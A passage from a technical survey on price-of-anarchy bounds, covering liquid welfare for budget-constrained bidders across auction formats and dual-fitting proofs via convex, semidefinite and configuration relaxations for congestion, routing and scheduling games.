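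Without budgets, the bound is the larger of 1/λ and κ. At μ = 1 both equal e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.582, the familiar guarantee of 63.2%. With budgets, the second term becomes κ + 1, and keeping μ = 1 would give only 2.582. A smaller μ spreads the bids over a wider range, which lowers κ and raises 1/λ. The two terms are equal when

1/μ = 2 − e^(−1/μ),

which gives μ ≈ 0.543 and a bound of about 2.188. Every coarse correlated equilibrium therefore achieves at least 45.7% of the optimal liquid welfare.

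No better guarantee is possible, even for one item and two bidders, as the following example shows. Bidder 1 has a very large value H and a budget of about 0.549, and bidder 2 has value 1 and no budget limit. Both always submit the same random bid t, which is at most x with probability α/(1 − x) for x between 0 and 1 − α, where α ≈ 0.159. Bidder 2 wins ties at zero, and bidder 1 wins all other ties. This is the earlier two-bidder example for coarse correlated equilibria, with α in place of 1/e and a bidder with a very large value but a limited budget in place of the bidder with value 0.

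Bidder 2 earns α on average, and no fixed bid earns her more. Bidder 1 wins about 84% of the time and spends her whole budget. If she switched to a fixed positive bid b of at most 1 − α, she would win with probability α/(1 − b) and pay αb/(1 − b) on average, so her chance of winning would be α plus her average payment. For higher bids, it would be less than that sum. A deviation within her budget therefore wins at most 0.159 + 0.549 (α plus her budget), or about 71% of the time, so she has no reason to switch.

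As H grows, the averages in the program approach these values:

| | Vᵢ | Lᵢ | Pᵢ | Dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0 |
| Bidder 2 | 1 | 0.159 | 0 | 0.549 |
| Total | 1.549 | 0.708 | 0.549 | 0.549 |

The ratio is 1.549/0.708 ≈ 2.188. In the optimum, bidder 1 gets the item with only the tiny probability 0.549/H, which is enough for her expected value to reach her budget, and bidder 2 gets it almost always. At the equilibrium, bidder 1 wins far more often, but the extra wins add nothing to liquid welfare.

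Complementary slackness explains this pattern. At the best μ, the constraint Pᵢ ≤ Lᵢ has a positive multiplier in the proof for a bidder at her budget, so she must pay her entire liquid value in a worst case. For any other bidder, a positive payment would leave slack in the bound, so she pays nothing in a worst case. The second constraint is also tight for bidder 2, since 0.457·1 − 0.543·0.549 ≈ 0.159.

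ChatGPT 5.6 Sol produced the first versions of this example and of the generalised second-price and all-pay auction examples below. Kroll and colleagues then verified and substantially rewrote them.

The same bound of 2.188 is exact for four kinds of first-price auction:

- simultaneous auctions in which each bidder's valuation is a maximum of additive functions
- simultaneous auctions with additive values in which each bidder chooses a single multiplier and bids that fraction of her value on every item
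- multi-unit auctions in which winners pay their own bids and each further unit adds no more value than the one before
- auctions of advertising slots in which winners pay their own bids per click

In simultaneous auctions, a bidder's charge is the sum of the highest competing bids on the items that bidder would get in the optimum. The optimum gives each item to at most one bidder, so the charges again add up to at most the revenue.

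### Bidders who care only about value

In *Optimal type-dependent liquid welfare guarantees for autobidding agents with budgets*, Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues (2026) had already proved the bound for the first of these four formats. They did so without a linear program, by converting bidders with budgets into bidders without them. Their framework also covers agents that don't maximise value minus payment, such as value maximisers. A value maximiser tries to win as much value as it can, as long as its payments don't exceed that value on average, and advertisers often give agents this goal.

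The 2025 paper by Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues doesn't yet treat budgets. In its model, agent i maximises her value minus σᵢ times her payment, where σᵢ runs from 0 for a value maximiser to 1 for an ordinary bidder. If no σᵢ is above about 0.79, the price of anarchy is at most 2. Above that threshold the bound rises, reaching 2.18 when ordinary bidders are present. Deng and colleagues had found the same two numbers in 2024 for mixed Nash equilibria with additive valuations. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues extended these results to coarse correlated equilibria and to valuations that are maxima of additive functions.

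The constant is the same as for budgets because a value maximiser can have the same role in the proof as a bidder who has spent her whole budget. The value maximiser may pay her entire liquid value, so her payments again count in addition to her own share of the optimum.

Well-chosen reserve prices improve these guarantees. Suppose values are additive, each item has a reserve price of at least a fraction η of its highest value, with η below 1, and every item sells. The bound is then 2 − η for value maximisers and e/(e − 1 + η) for ordinary bidders. With η = 1/2, the guaranteed fraction rises from 50% to 67% for value maximisers and from 63% to 82% for ordinary bidders.

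Under the restriction to a single multiplier, the bound for ordinary bidders with budgets stays at 2.188. For value maximisers with budgets, Kroll and colleagues cite an earlier result that the price of anarchy grows linearly with the number of bidders, although every Nash equilibrium is efficient without budgets. An advertiser's objective can therefore matter more for efficiency than its budget.

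### Second-price payments and overbidding

In a second-price auction, a high bid can deter rivals without producing revenue. The charges may therefore exceed the payments, so the proof has to compare the charges with the winning bids instead. This comparison gives κ = 0 and ν = μ/λ, and it requires the assumption Lᵢ ≥ Mᵢ.

Without this assumption, no guarantee is possible. In the earlier second-price equilibrium with zero welfare, the winner bids 1 for an item worth nothing to her. The assumption excludes this case because her willingness to pay, 1, exceeds her liquid value, 0.

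The assumption is mild in two ways. It applies only on average, so a bidder may sometimes bid more than her value if she bids less at other times. It also restricts only equilibrium bids, so she can deviate to any bid within her budget. This avoids equilibria that survive only because the rules forbid a profitable high bid.

The proof for second-price auctions uses this freedom. A bidder can bid high enough on the items she wants to win them almost always, while paying only the highest competing bids. After she dilutes this deviation to fit her budget, her expected utility is at least nearly Vᵢ − Dᵢ. With λ close to 1 and μ = 1, the bound is max{1 + 1, 0 + 1 + 1} = 2. It is exact and holds for all valuations in which extra items never lower the total value. Without budgets the first term is still 2, so budgets do not make the worst case worse.

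In a generalised second-price auction, the highest bidder gets the best advertising slot, the next bidder gets the next slot, and so on. Each pays the next-highest bid per click. The bid that wins the second slot also sets the price of the first, so most displaced bids produce revenue, but the top bid does not. Kroll and colleagues therefore use both payments and winning bids in the linking constraint, with ν = 1 and κ = (μ − λ)/λ. With the λ from first-price auctions, μ = 1 gives a bound of 1 + e/(e − 1) ≈ 2.582 with budgets, and μ ≈ 1.763 gives 2.310 without them.

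Both values are exact when the ban on overbidding applies only on average. If bidders never bid more than their value per click, 2.310 is still a valid bound without budgets, but the worst known example has a ratio of only 1.259, so the exact value could be much lower.

### Uniform prices and all-pay auctions

In a uniform price auction, a seller offers several identical units, and every winner pays the highest losing bid per unit. In *On the Inefficiency of Standard Multi-Unit Auctions*, de Keijzer, Markakis and colleagues (2013) proved an upper bound of 3.146 on the price of anarchy for bidders whose valuations have diminishing returns. Their worst example with k units had a ratio of 2 − 1/k. Kroll and colleagues find the exact value, 2.188, for coarse correlated equilibria, with or without budgets, when each bidder names one price and a quantity. Their result does not cover auctions in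 which a bidder can name a different price for each unit.

Efficiency can suffer even without budgets, as a small example shows. Five units are for sale. Bidder 1 wants one unit and values it at 20, bidder 2 wants one and values it at 24, and bidder 3 wants three and values each at 15. Bidder 1 bids 10 each for two units, bidder 2 bids 12 each for two, and bidder 3 bids zero for one unit. All bids win and the price is zero, so bidder 3 earns 15. If she took three units, she would push the price to 10 and earn 3·(15 − 10) = 15, so she has no reason to ask for more. Welfare is 20 + 24 + 15 = 59 out of a possible 89, because the first two bidders each hold a unit they can't use. Larger versions of this example approach the ratio of 2.188.

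The proof of the upper bound uses a deviation that randomises over both the number of units and the price. The model ChatGPT 6 Astra developed this proof from the researchers' directions and an earlier starting point, and the researchers then checked and rewrote it.

In an all-pay auction, losers pay their bids too. A bidder can draw her bid from the distribution of the highest competing bid and add a tiny amount. For a single item, she wins at least half the time by symmetry, and her average payment is about equal to the average highest competing bid. This gives λ ≈ 1/2, μ = 1 and κ ≈ 2, so the bound is 2 without budgets and 3 with them. The same argument works for several items if the valuations are subadditive, meaning that a bundle is never worth more than the total value of its parts.

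A single item is enough to attain the bound of 3. Bidder 1 has a very large value H and a budget of 1/2, and bids uniformly between 0 and 1. Bidder 2 has value 1 and no budget limit. He bids zero with probability 1 − 1/H and uniformly between 0 and 1 otherwise, and loses ties at zero. Neither can gain by deviating. Bidder 1 wins almost always but counts for only 1/2. The optimum is close to 1/2 + 1, since bidder 1 needs the item only rarely to fill her budget.

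| Auction | Bound without budgets | Bound with budgets | Guaranteed fraction with budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four first-price formats above | 1.582 | 2.188 | 0.457 |
| Simultaneous second-price* | 2 | 2 | 0.500 |
| Uniform price* | 2.188 | 2.188 | 0.457 |
| Generalised second-price* | 2.310 | 2.582 | 0.387 |
| All-pay, subadditive valuations | 2 | 3 | 0.333 |
| First-price, subadditive valuations | 2 | at most 3 | at least 0.333 |

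*Assuming no overbidding on average.

Only the bound in the last row with budgets may not be exact. Simultaneous first-price auctions with subadditive valuations have the same λ, μ and κ as all-pay auctions, which proves a bound of 3, but the worst known example is the single-item one with ratio 2.188. Any worse example would need at least three items, because a subadditive valuation of two items is always a maximum of additive functions. A subadditive valuation of three items may not be, for instance if any one or two items are worth 1 and all three together are worth 2. The guaranteed fraction for these auctions therefore lies between 33.3% and 45.7%.

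## Convex and semidefinite relaxations of the optimum

The program for bidders with budgets, like all the programs before it, has an equilibrium inside it. A second family of proofs uses a program that describes only the planner's problem of finding the cheapest outcome. The equilibrium then supplies a solution of the dual. If the value of this dual solution is at least a fraction ρ of the equilibrium's cost, weak duality gives

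ρ·C(s) ≤ dual value ≤ C(s*),

so the equilibrium costs at most 1/ρ times the optimum. This technique is dual fitting. It comes from the study of approximation algorithms, where the output of an algorithm takes the place of the equilibrium.

Kulkarni and Mirrokni (2015), in *Robust Price of Anarchy Bounds via LP and Fenchel Duality*, turned dual fitting into a general method for games:

1. Write the planner's problem as a program with whole-number variables for the players' choices.
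2. Relax it to a linear or convex program.
3. Take the dual, which has one variable for each player and one for each resource.
4. Set each player's variable to a multiple of her cost at the equilibrium, and each resource's variable to a multiple of its congestion there. The equilibrium conditions should then imply the dual constraints.
5. Compare the dual value with the equilibrium's cost.

Most of the work is in the second step, because the relaxation has to be one whose dual constraints resemble equilibrium conditions.

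### Relaxations and integrality gaps

Let x(i, A) be 1 if player i takes action A and 0 otherwise. The planner chooses these numbers so that each player takes exactly one action. A relaxation makes this problem easier by dropping or loosening constraints. Here, x(i, A) can be any non-negative fraction, as long as each player's fractions add up to 1. Every outcome of the game is still feasible, so the relaxed optimum is at most the true one, and any feasible dual solution gives a lower bound on both.

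Dual fitting cannot prove a price-of-anarchy bound below the integrality gap, which is the worst ratio between the true optimum and the relaxed one. This is because an equilibrium's cost is at least the true optimum, while a dual solution's value is at most the relaxed optimum.

The obvious relaxation, which lets players split their weight among resources, can have a very large gap. Suppose a single player of weight 1 must choose one of n resources, each with a cost equal to its load. Any choice costs 1, but in the relaxation she can put 1/n of her weight on each resource, for a total cost of n·(1/n)² = 1/n. The gap is therefore at least n, so we can't use this relaxation to prove any constant bound, even though a one-player game has no inefficiency.

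### Convex conjugates and Fenchel duality

The total cost in this example is a sum of squared loads, so the relaxed program is convex but not linear. To take its dual, we replace each convex function by straight lines that lie below it. The convex conjugate of a function f gives the height of these lines:

f*(y) = max over x of (y·x − f(x)).

The definition implies f(x) ≥ y·x − f*(y) for all x and y. For each y, the right side is the highest line with slope y that never rises above f.

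For f(x) = ax² with a > 0, the expression yx − ax² is largest at x = y/(2a), so f*(y) = y²/(4a). With a = 1 and y = 2, the inequality is x² ≥ 2x − 1, and the line touches the parabola at x = 1.

Once lines replace the convex terms, the program is linear and ordinary duality applies. The variables of the Fenchel dual are the slopes of these lines and the usual multipliers. Each slope y adds −f*(y) to the dual objective. In a congestion game, each resource has one slope, which acts as a price per unit of load.

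### The bound of 2.618 for weighted players

Kulkarni and Mirrokni use this method to recover the known bound for weighted congestion games with affine costs. A proof of this type is short enough to give in full when each resource's cost equals its load. Player i has weight wᵢ, and the load Lₑ is the total weight on resource e. Player i's cost for action A is wᵢ times the sum of the loads on the resources in A, so the total cost is Σₑ Lₑ².

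**The relaxation.** To reduce the integrality gap, choose a number a between 0 and 1 and replace Lₑ² by

a·Lₑ² + (1 − a)·Σᵢ wᵢ²,

where i runs over the players on e. In a real outcome, the square of a sum of non-negative numbers is at least the sum of their squares, so this replacement never raises the cost. The program still gives a lower bound on the optimum. In a fractional solution, the new term charges each player wᵢ² times the fraction of her that uses e, so she can't reduce it by spreading out. In the example with one player and n resources, the relaxed optimum rises from 1/n to a/n + 1 − a.

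**The dual.** For any prices yₑ, the conjugate inequality gives a·Lₑ² ≥ yₑLₑ − yₑ²/(4a). The objective is now linear in the fractions x(i, A). The coefficient of x(i, A) is

wᵢ·Σₑ (yₑ + (1 − a)wᵢ), where e runs over the resources in A.

Since a player's fractions add up to 1, her share of the cost is at least her smallest coefficient. Let αᵢ be any number no larger than that. The dual program is

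maximise Σᵢ αᵢ − Σₑ yₑ²/(4a)
subject to αᵢ ≤ wᵢ·Σₑ (yₑ + (1 − a)wᵢ) for every player i and action A.

**The fitting.** A player who switches to A at an equilibrium s finds a load of at most Lₑ + wᵢ on each resource, so

Cᵢ(s) ≤ wᵢ·Σₑ (Lₑ + wᵢ).

Let δ = 1 − a, and set αᵢ = δCᵢ(s) and yₑ = δLₑ. The dual constraint is then the equilibrium condition multiplied by δ, so these values are a feasible dual solution.

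**The value.** The players' costs add up to Σₑ Lₑ² = C(s), so the dual objective is

δ·C(s) − δ²/(4(1 − δ))·C(s).

The derivative with respect to δ is zero when 5(1 − δ)² = 1, which gives δ = 1 − 1/√5 ≈ 0.553. The value is then (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.382 times the equilibrium's cost, and the price of anarchy is at most the reciprocal, (3 + √5)/2 ≈ 2.618.

We can check this on the game with six roads and three players. Its bad equilibrium has cost 15, so the dual solution has value 0.382·15 ≈ 5.73, slightly below the true optimum of 6.

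The original relaxation corresponds to a = 1. Its dual constraint, αᵢ ≤ wᵢ·Σₑ yₑ, has no counterpart to the wᵢ² term in the equilibrium condition. That term accounts for the load a player adds to a resource when she switches to it. If she considers moving to an empty resource, yₑ = δLₑ is zero, so the constraint forces αᵢ to be zero whatever her current cost.

The proof extends to coarse correlated equilibria with one extra step, an application of Jensen's inequality. The dual variables become αᵢ = δE[Cᵢ(s)] and yₑ = δE[Lₑ], where s is drawn from the equilibrium distribution. The coarse correlated condition for the fixed action A gives the dual constraint. The dual objective now subtracts a multiple of E[Lₑ]², and E[Lₑ]² ≤ E[Lₑ²] by Jensen's inequality, so the dual value is still at least 0.382 times the expected cost.

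If a resource's cost is a constant multiple of its load, that constant multiplies every term for the resource and the proof is unchanged. Adding a constant to the cost only leaves slack in the dual constraints.

### What the relaxation adds to a smoothness proof

The same inequalities also give a smoothness proof. Comparing s with a fixed optimal outcome s*, instead of with the relaxation, gives

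Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ (1/δ)·C(s*) + δ/(4(1 − δ))·C(s).

At the best δ, this is the smoothness pair λ ≈ 1.809 and μ ≈ 0.309, and λ/(1 − μ) is again 2.618. Duality therefore gives the same bound as smoothness for this game. It proves slightly more, because it compares the equilibrium with a planner who can split players among several actions, at the adjusted cost. It also gives a systematic way to look for a proof when nobody can guess the smoothness inequality.

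The bound of 2.618 is tight for weighted players. Let φ ≈ 1.618 be the golden ratio, and let player j have weight 1/φʲ and choose between resources j and j + 1. The cost of resource j per unit of weight is φ²ʲ times its load, except that resource 1 has the same cost function as resource 2. If every player takes the higher-numbered resource, each is alone and has cost φ². A player who switched would join the previous player, whose weight is φ times her own, and her cost would be 1 + φ = φ². The first player would move to an empty resource and also have cost φ². No player gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. If everyone takes the lower-numbered resource instead, the first player has cost φ² and every other player has cost 1. With n players, the ratio of the two total costs is nφ²/(n − 1 + φ²), which is about 2.25 for ten players and 2.58 for a hundred, and approaches 2.618 as n grows.

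For players of equal size, the proof also gives 2.618 instead of the exact 5/2, because it treats loads as real numbers. Relaxations that keep track of whole-number loads can recover 5/2.

### Routing over time

The main new application in Kulkarni and Mirrokni's paper is temporal routing, in which packets travel through a network and wait in queues. A packet's size determines how long the packet takes to cross an edge, and its weight determines how much its arrival time counts in the social cost. When several packets are waiting for an edge, a local rule determines which goes first. The designer controls only this rule, called a coordination mechanism.

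Games in which packets queue along their routes are hard to analyse because one packet's change of route can delay distant packets through a chain of queues. Bhattacharya, Kulkarni and Mirrokni, in *Coordination Mechanisms for Selfish Routing over Time on a Tree*, had proved guarantees for tree networks in which all packets start at one source. Kulkarni and Mirrokni later used dual solutions to prove the first guarantee for general networks, under the Highest Density First rule, which gives priority to the packet with the most weight per unit of size.

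*Competitive Packet Routing with Priority Lists* (Harks, Peis and colleagues, 2018) gives an upper bound of 4D² on the price of anarchy for coarse correlated equilibria, where D is the length of the longest path that a packet can take. It also gives examples in which the price of anarchy reaches D/16. For D = 32, the exact value could therefore be anywhere between 2 and 4,096. The upper bound is weak for long paths, but it doesn't depend on the number of packets.

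Harks and colleagues adapt the proof to a model with equal-sized packets, in which one packet can enter each edge per time step. Each edge has its own priority list, which can order the players in any way. The price of anarchy is at most 6D² − D and can be as high as D/4. Here D now counts an edge with no travel time as having length 1. Even the best equilibrium can be worse than the optimum by a factor that grows with √D.

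In this model, some games have no pure equilibrium, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, but the bound also covers coarse correlated equilibria.

If all edges use the same priority list, the guarantee depends on the number of packets instead. For n packets with the same origin and destination and a shortest path of length Δ, the exact price of anarchy is 1 + (n − 1)/(2Δ), which is 2 for 11 packets and Δ = 5. This is the ratio when all packets enter a path of length Δ one after another, while at the optimum none has to wait. Giving each edge its own list can avoid this loss. On one family of networks that generalises Braess's example, every common list gives a ratio of (n + 1)/2 when the source–sink paths have travel time 1, but suitable separate lists make every equilibrium optimal.

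Kulkarni and Mirrokni also give the first guarantees for scheduling games in which the aim is to save energy, and they reprove known bounds for competitive facility location and simultaneous second-price auctions. Kulkarni's thesis, *Design of Scheduling Algorithms Using Game Theoretic Ideas* (2015), describes the method as the first framework based on linear or convex duality that covers coarse correlated equilibria. This is true of frameworks that use programs for the optimum, but Nadav and Roughgarden had earlier used duality for the coarse correlated equilibria of a single game.

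### A semidefinite relaxation

For each new game, Kulkarni and Mirrokni's recipe needs a suitable relaxation, such as the one with the extra wᵢ² term. *Selfish, Local and Online Scheduling via Vector Fitting* (Kashaev, 2026) uses the same relaxation for every game whose total cost is quadratic in the choices x(i, A). These games include all those whose total cost is a sum of costs from single players and pairs of players.

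The relaxation is a semidefinite program whose variable is a positive semidefinite matrix, meaning that its entries are the inner products of some list of vectors. The entry for (i, A) and (k, B) stands for the product x(i, A)·x(k, B), so the quadratic cost becomes linear in the matrix. An extra row contains the values x(i, A). In an actual outcome, each x(i, A) is 0 or 1, so x² = x, and the relaxation therefore requires the diagonal entries to equal the entries in the extra row. The entries must also be non-negative, and each player's diagonal entries must add up to 1. Every actual outcome gives a matrix that satisfies these conditions, but some matrices that satisfy them don't correspond to any outcome.

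The dual has a vector v(i, A) for each possible choice, one further vector v₀, and a number αᵢ for each player. Let c(i, A) be the cost that a choice creates on its own, and let q(i, A; k, B) be the extra cost when player i chooses A and player k chooses B. The dual is

maximise Σᵢ αᵢ − ½‖v₀‖²
subject to αᵢ ≤ c(i, A) − ½‖v(i, A)‖² + ⟨v₀, v(i, A)⟩ for every choice,
and ⟨v(i, A), v(k, B)⟩ ≤ q(i, A; k, B) for every two choices by different players.

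(Kashaev imposes a similar constraint on two actions of the same player, which all the vectors below satisfy.)

We can check weak duality without any theory of semidefinite programs. Take an optimal outcome, and write vᵢ for the vector of the choice that player i makes there. Adding up the first constraints and completing the square gives

Σᵢ αᵢ − ½‖v₀‖² ≤ Σᵢ c(i, s*ᵢ) + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vₖ⟩ − ½‖v₀ − Σᵢ vᵢ‖²,

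where the second sum on the right runs over pairs of players. By the second constraint, each inner product is at most the cost that the pair creates. Dropping the last term, which is never positive, leaves the total cost of the optimum. The bound is loose to the extent that v₀ differs from the sum of the optimal players' vectors. In a dual fitting proof, some loss of this kind is hard to avoid, because we build v₀ from the equilibrium.

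### Building vectors from an equilibrium

For weighted players on resources whose cost equals their load, the vectors have one coordinate for each resource. A player i of weight wᵢ adds wᵢ² to the total cost for each resource she uses, and each pair of players i and k adds another 2wᵢwₖ for each resource they share.

The first dual constraint should turn into the equilibrium condition, so ⟨v₀, v(i, A)⟩ should be proportional to wᵢ times the sum of the loads on A. This suggests the following choice, with a and δ = 1 − a as before:

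- v(i, A) has the entry √(2a)·wᵢ for each resource in A and zero elsewhere.
- v₀ has the entry δLₑ/√(2a) for each resource e.

The first constraint becomes

αᵢ ≤ (1 − a)·Σₑ wᵢ² + δwᵢ·Σₑ Lₑ,

where e runs over the resources in A. Since 1 − a = δ, this again follows from the equilibrium condition when αᵢ = δCᵢ(s). On each shared resource, the second constraint requires 2a·wᵢwₖ ≤ 2wᵢwₖ, which holds because a is at most 1. Finally, ½‖v₀‖² is δ²/(4a) times the equilibrium's cost, so the dual value is the same as in the convex program and the bound is again 2.618.

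### Three ways to run a machine

The semidefinite program is more useful for scheduling, where the order of the jobs matters. Each job i chooses a machine e, on which it takes time pₑᵢ. The social cost is the sum of the completion times, each multiplied by the job's weight wᵢ. Once the jobs have chosen, this cost is lowest if every machine runs its jobs in increasing order of rₑᵢ = pₑᵢ/wᵢ. This order is Smith's Rule, which is the same as Highest Density First.

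Under Smith's Rule, two jobs i and k on the same machine e create an extra cost of wᵢwₖ·min{rₑᵢ, rₑₖ}, because the job with the larger ratio has to wait for the other. To write this cost as an inner product, Kashaev uses functions of a variable t instead of lists of numbers. If job i chooses machine e, its function equals wᵢ from t = 0 to t = rₑᵢ and zero afterwards. The inner product of two functions on the same machine is the integral of their product, which equals the extra cost because both functions are nonzero only up to t = min{rₑᵢ, rₑₖ}. Functions on different machines have an inner product of zero. The second dual constraint therefore always holds with equality.

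Now let v₀ be half the sum of the rectangles that the jobs choose at the equilibrium, and let αᵢ be half of job i's weighted completion time. A rectangle's squared length is wᵢ²rₑᵢ = wᵢpₑᵢ, so the first constraint, multiplied by 2, says that job i's weighted completion time is at most

wᵢpₑᵢ + Σₖ wᵢwₖ·min{rₑᵢ, rₑₖ}, where k runs over the jobs on machine e.

If job i moved to e, it would have to wait only for the jobs ahead of it, so its cost there would be no more than this. The constraint therefore follows from the equilibrium condition. In ‖v₀‖², each pair of jobs on the same machine appears twice, while it appears only once in the total cost, so ‖v₀‖² ≤ ¼·2C(s) = ½C(s). The dual value is at least

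½C(s) − ¼C(s) = ¼C(s),

which proves a bound of 4. The bound is exact, even if all jobs take one unit of time and differ only in which machines they may use.

The slack in the first constraint comes from the jobs behind job i. Under Smith's Rule, a job with a small ratio goes ahead of others, and its own cost doesn't include the delay it causes them. Proportional Sharing includes that delay in the job's cost. Under this rule, a machine works on all its unfinished jobs at once and divides its capacity in proportion to their weights. Job i's weighted completion time is its own cost wᵢpₑᵢ plus wᵢwₖ·min{rₑᵢ, rₑₖ} for every other job k on the machine. This is also the amount by which job i raises the total cost under Smith's Rule.

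Each pair now counts twice in the equilibrium's cost, so ‖v₀‖² is smaller relative to C(s). The constants from the previous subsection work again and give a bound of 2.618 on the coordination ratio, which compares an equilibrium under the chosen rule with the best schedule under Smith's Rule. This benchmark is harder than the one used in the price of anarchy, where the planner must also use the chosen rule.

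The third policy, Rand, puts the jobs in a random order. Job i comes after job k with probability rₑᵢ/(rₑᵢ + rₑₖ), so each of the two expects to lose

wᵢwₖ·rₑᵢrₑₖ/(rₑᵢ + rₑₖ)

because of the other. This too is an inner product, since the integral of r·exp(−rt) times r′·exp(−r′t) over all t ≥ 0 is rr′/(r + r′). The rectangles become decaying curves whose squared length is only half the job's own cost wᵢpₑᵢ. With these curves as the vectors v(i, A), v₀ equal to 3/4 of their sum at the equilibrium, and αᵢ equal to 3/4 of the job's weighted completion time, the dual value is at least

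(3/4 − 9/32)·C(s) = (15/32)·C(s),

which gives a coordination ratio of at most 32/15 ≈ 2.133.

Suppose two jobs of weight 1 take one and two units of time on the same machine. Under Smith's Rule they finish at times 1 and 3, and under Proportional Sharing at times 2 and 3. Rand runs the short job first with probability 2/3.

| Policy | Total cost of the two jobs | Guarantee against the best Smith's Rule schedule |
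|---|---|---|
| Smith's Rule | 4 | 4 (exact) |
| Proportional Sharing | 5 | 2.618 (exact) |
| Rand | 4.33 | 2.133 |

Smith's Rule minimizes the weighted sum of completion times for any fixed assignment, but it has the weakest guarantee because it gives jobs poor incentives when they choose machines. Rand keeps most of the better incentives of Proportional Sharing and increases the sum by less.

The bound for Rand falls to 2 if every job's processing time on a machine is proportional to its weight. The ratios on each machine are then equal, so the vectors can be longer without violating the second constraint. The bound is also 2 even without this condition if the planner has to use Rand, because that raises the costs on the right side of the constraint.

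In 2011, Richard Cole and colleagues used smoothness and similar inner products to prove the bounds of 4, 2.618 and 2.133 for scheduling, and asked whether they extend to routing. Kashaev's proof shows that they do when a job can use a set of machines, such as the edges of a path, and its cost is the sum of its completion times on them. The vectors gain entries for every machine in the set. In this model, unlike in temporal routing, a delay on one edge doesn't change when the job arrives at the next, which helps explain why the guarantees don't grow with path length.

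All three bounds also hold for coarse correlated equilibria. We can average v₀ and the αᵢ over the equilibrium distribution, since the squared length of an average vector is at most the average squared length.

### Local search and online assignment

The dual fitting proofs for scheduling need only one inequality per job, which bounds some amount charged to the job by what the job would add on any other machine if the other jobs stayed where they are. If the charges add up to at least the total cost, the proof applies whether selfish jobs or an algorithm produced the schedule.

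A local search algorithm starts from any assignment and moves one job at a time to another machine, as long as each move lowers the total cost under Smith's Rule. It stops at a local optimum. The amount a job adds to this total is its weighted completion time under Proportional Sharing, so the local optima are exactly the pure equilibria of the Proportional Sharing game. A local optimum therefore has a total cost at most 2.618 times that of the true optimum, a ratio that José Correa and Felipe Muñoz had already shown to be exact.

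Under Smith's Rule, let C be the total cost of the local optimum, and let η be the part that comes from the jobs' own processing times. The charges add up to 2C − η, because each pair's cost counts twice, and the dual value is 0.382·(2C − η). In general we know only that η ≤ C. But if each job takes the same time on every machine that it may use, η is the same in every schedule and is at most the optimal cost C*. Then

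0.382·(2C − C*) ≤ C*,

and the ratio falls to (5 + √5)/4 ≈ 1.809.

Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues found a better algorithm for the general case. It moves each job to the machine that minimises the job's own cost plus about 0.591 times the cost it shares with other jobs. Kashaev uses his vectors to show that a local optimum of this rule costs at most 1.809 times the true optimum, and he gives an example with a ratio of 1.791. He describes this as the best known combinatorial algorithm for the problem. More complicated algorithms that round the solution of a relaxation achieve a ratio of about 1.36.

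In the online version, jobs arrive one at a time in an order chosen by an adversary. An algorithm must assign each job to a machine immediately, though the machines can still run their jobs in the best order. The greedy algorithm puts each job where it raises the total cost the least. The proof sets αᵢ to half of this increase and uses the same rectangles as for Smith's Rule. The dual constraint holds when job i arrives because the increase on its chosen machine is at most the increase it would cause on any other. It still holds at the end because later jobs only add to its right side. The increases add up to the total cost, and the dual value is again at least a quarter of it, so greedy's total cost is at most 4 times the optimum. Gupta and colleagues had shown this bound earlier by another method.

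Kashaev proves the same ratio for a randomised algorithm. The algorithm assigns each new job to a machine at random, choosing the probabilities so that all the machines it might use are equally good by a measure of added cost. The dual solution uses these probabilities in place of a mixed equilibrium.

### Identical machines

Smith's Rule has a much lower price of anarchy when each job can run on any machine and takes the same time on all of them. Tsuyoshi Kawaguchi and Seiki Kyan proved in 1986 that it is (1 + √2)/2 ≈ 1.207 for pure equilibria.

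Suppose there are ten machines, three long jobs, each with length and weight 2.4, and a very large number of tiny jobs whose total length and total weight are both 10. All jobs have the same ratio of weight to length, so we can break ties in favor of the tiny jobs. At an equilibrium, the tiny jobs occupy all ten machines until time 1, and the long jobs finish at time 3.4. The total weighted completion time is about 5 for the tiny jobs and 3·2.4·3.4 = 24.48 for the long ones, or 29.48 altogether. The planner would start the long jobs immediately on three machines and put the tiny jobs on the other seven, for a total of about 3·2.4² + 7.14 = 24.42. The ratio is 29.48/24.42 ≈ 1.207.

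A proof that also covers mixed equilibria cannot give the bound of 1.207, because mixed equilibria can cost 3/2 times the optimum even when all jobs have equal weight. Kashaev therefore begins with a result by Uwe Schwiegelshohn, who showed that the worst pure equilibria all have the form of the example, with tiny jobs everywhere and fewer long jobs than machines. For these instances, Kashaev constructs vectors whose dual value equals the optimal cost, so the relaxation has no integrality gap and the ratio comes entirely from the jobs' behaviour.

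## Configuration linear programs for congestion games

A configuration linear program has one variable for each full assignment of players, called a configuration, either to the whole game or to one resource. Because configurations contain whole players, the program can recover the exact bound of 5/2, which the convex relaxation does not give. Konstantin Makarychev and Maxim Sviridenko had used such programs to design approximation algorithms, which round a fractional solution to whole numbers. In *Game Efficiency through Linear Programming Duality*, Nguyen (2017) instead applied Kulkarni and Mirrokni's dual fitting method, which requires no rounding, to these programs.

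### One variable for each outcome

Let z(s) be 1 if the planner chooses the outcome s, and let f(i, a) be 1 if player i takes action a. The relaxed program allows fractions:

minimise Σₛ z(s)·C(s)
subject to Σₛ z(s) = 1,
Σₛ z(s) = f(i, a) for every i and a, where s runs over the outcomes with sᵢ = a,
Σₐ f(i, a) ≥ 1 for every player i,
and all variables non-negative.

A feasible z is a probability distribution over outcomes. Its average cost is at least the cost of the cheapest outcome, so this program has no integrality gap.

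The dual has a variable αᵢ ≥ 0 for each player, a variable γ(i, a) for each player and action, and a single variable β:

maximise Σᵢ αᵢ + β
subject to αᵢ ≤ γ(i, a) for every player i and action a,
and β + Σᵢ γ(i, tᵢ) ≤ C(t) for every outcome t.

Now take a coarse correlated equilibrium σ of a (λ, μ)-smooth game, and set

αᵢ = E[Cᵢ(s)]/λ, γ(i, a) = E[Cᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ)]/λ, and β = −μ·E[C(s)]/λ,

with s drawn from σ. After multiplying by λ, the constraint for player i and action a is the coarse correlated condition

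E[Cᵢ(s)] ≤ E[Cᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ)].

The constraint for an outcome t becomes

Σᵢ E[Cᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] ≤ λ·C(t) + μ·E[C(s)],

which is the smoothness inequality averaged over σ. The dual solution is therefore feasible, and its value is (1 − μ)/λ times the expected cost of the equilibrium. By weak duality, the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ).

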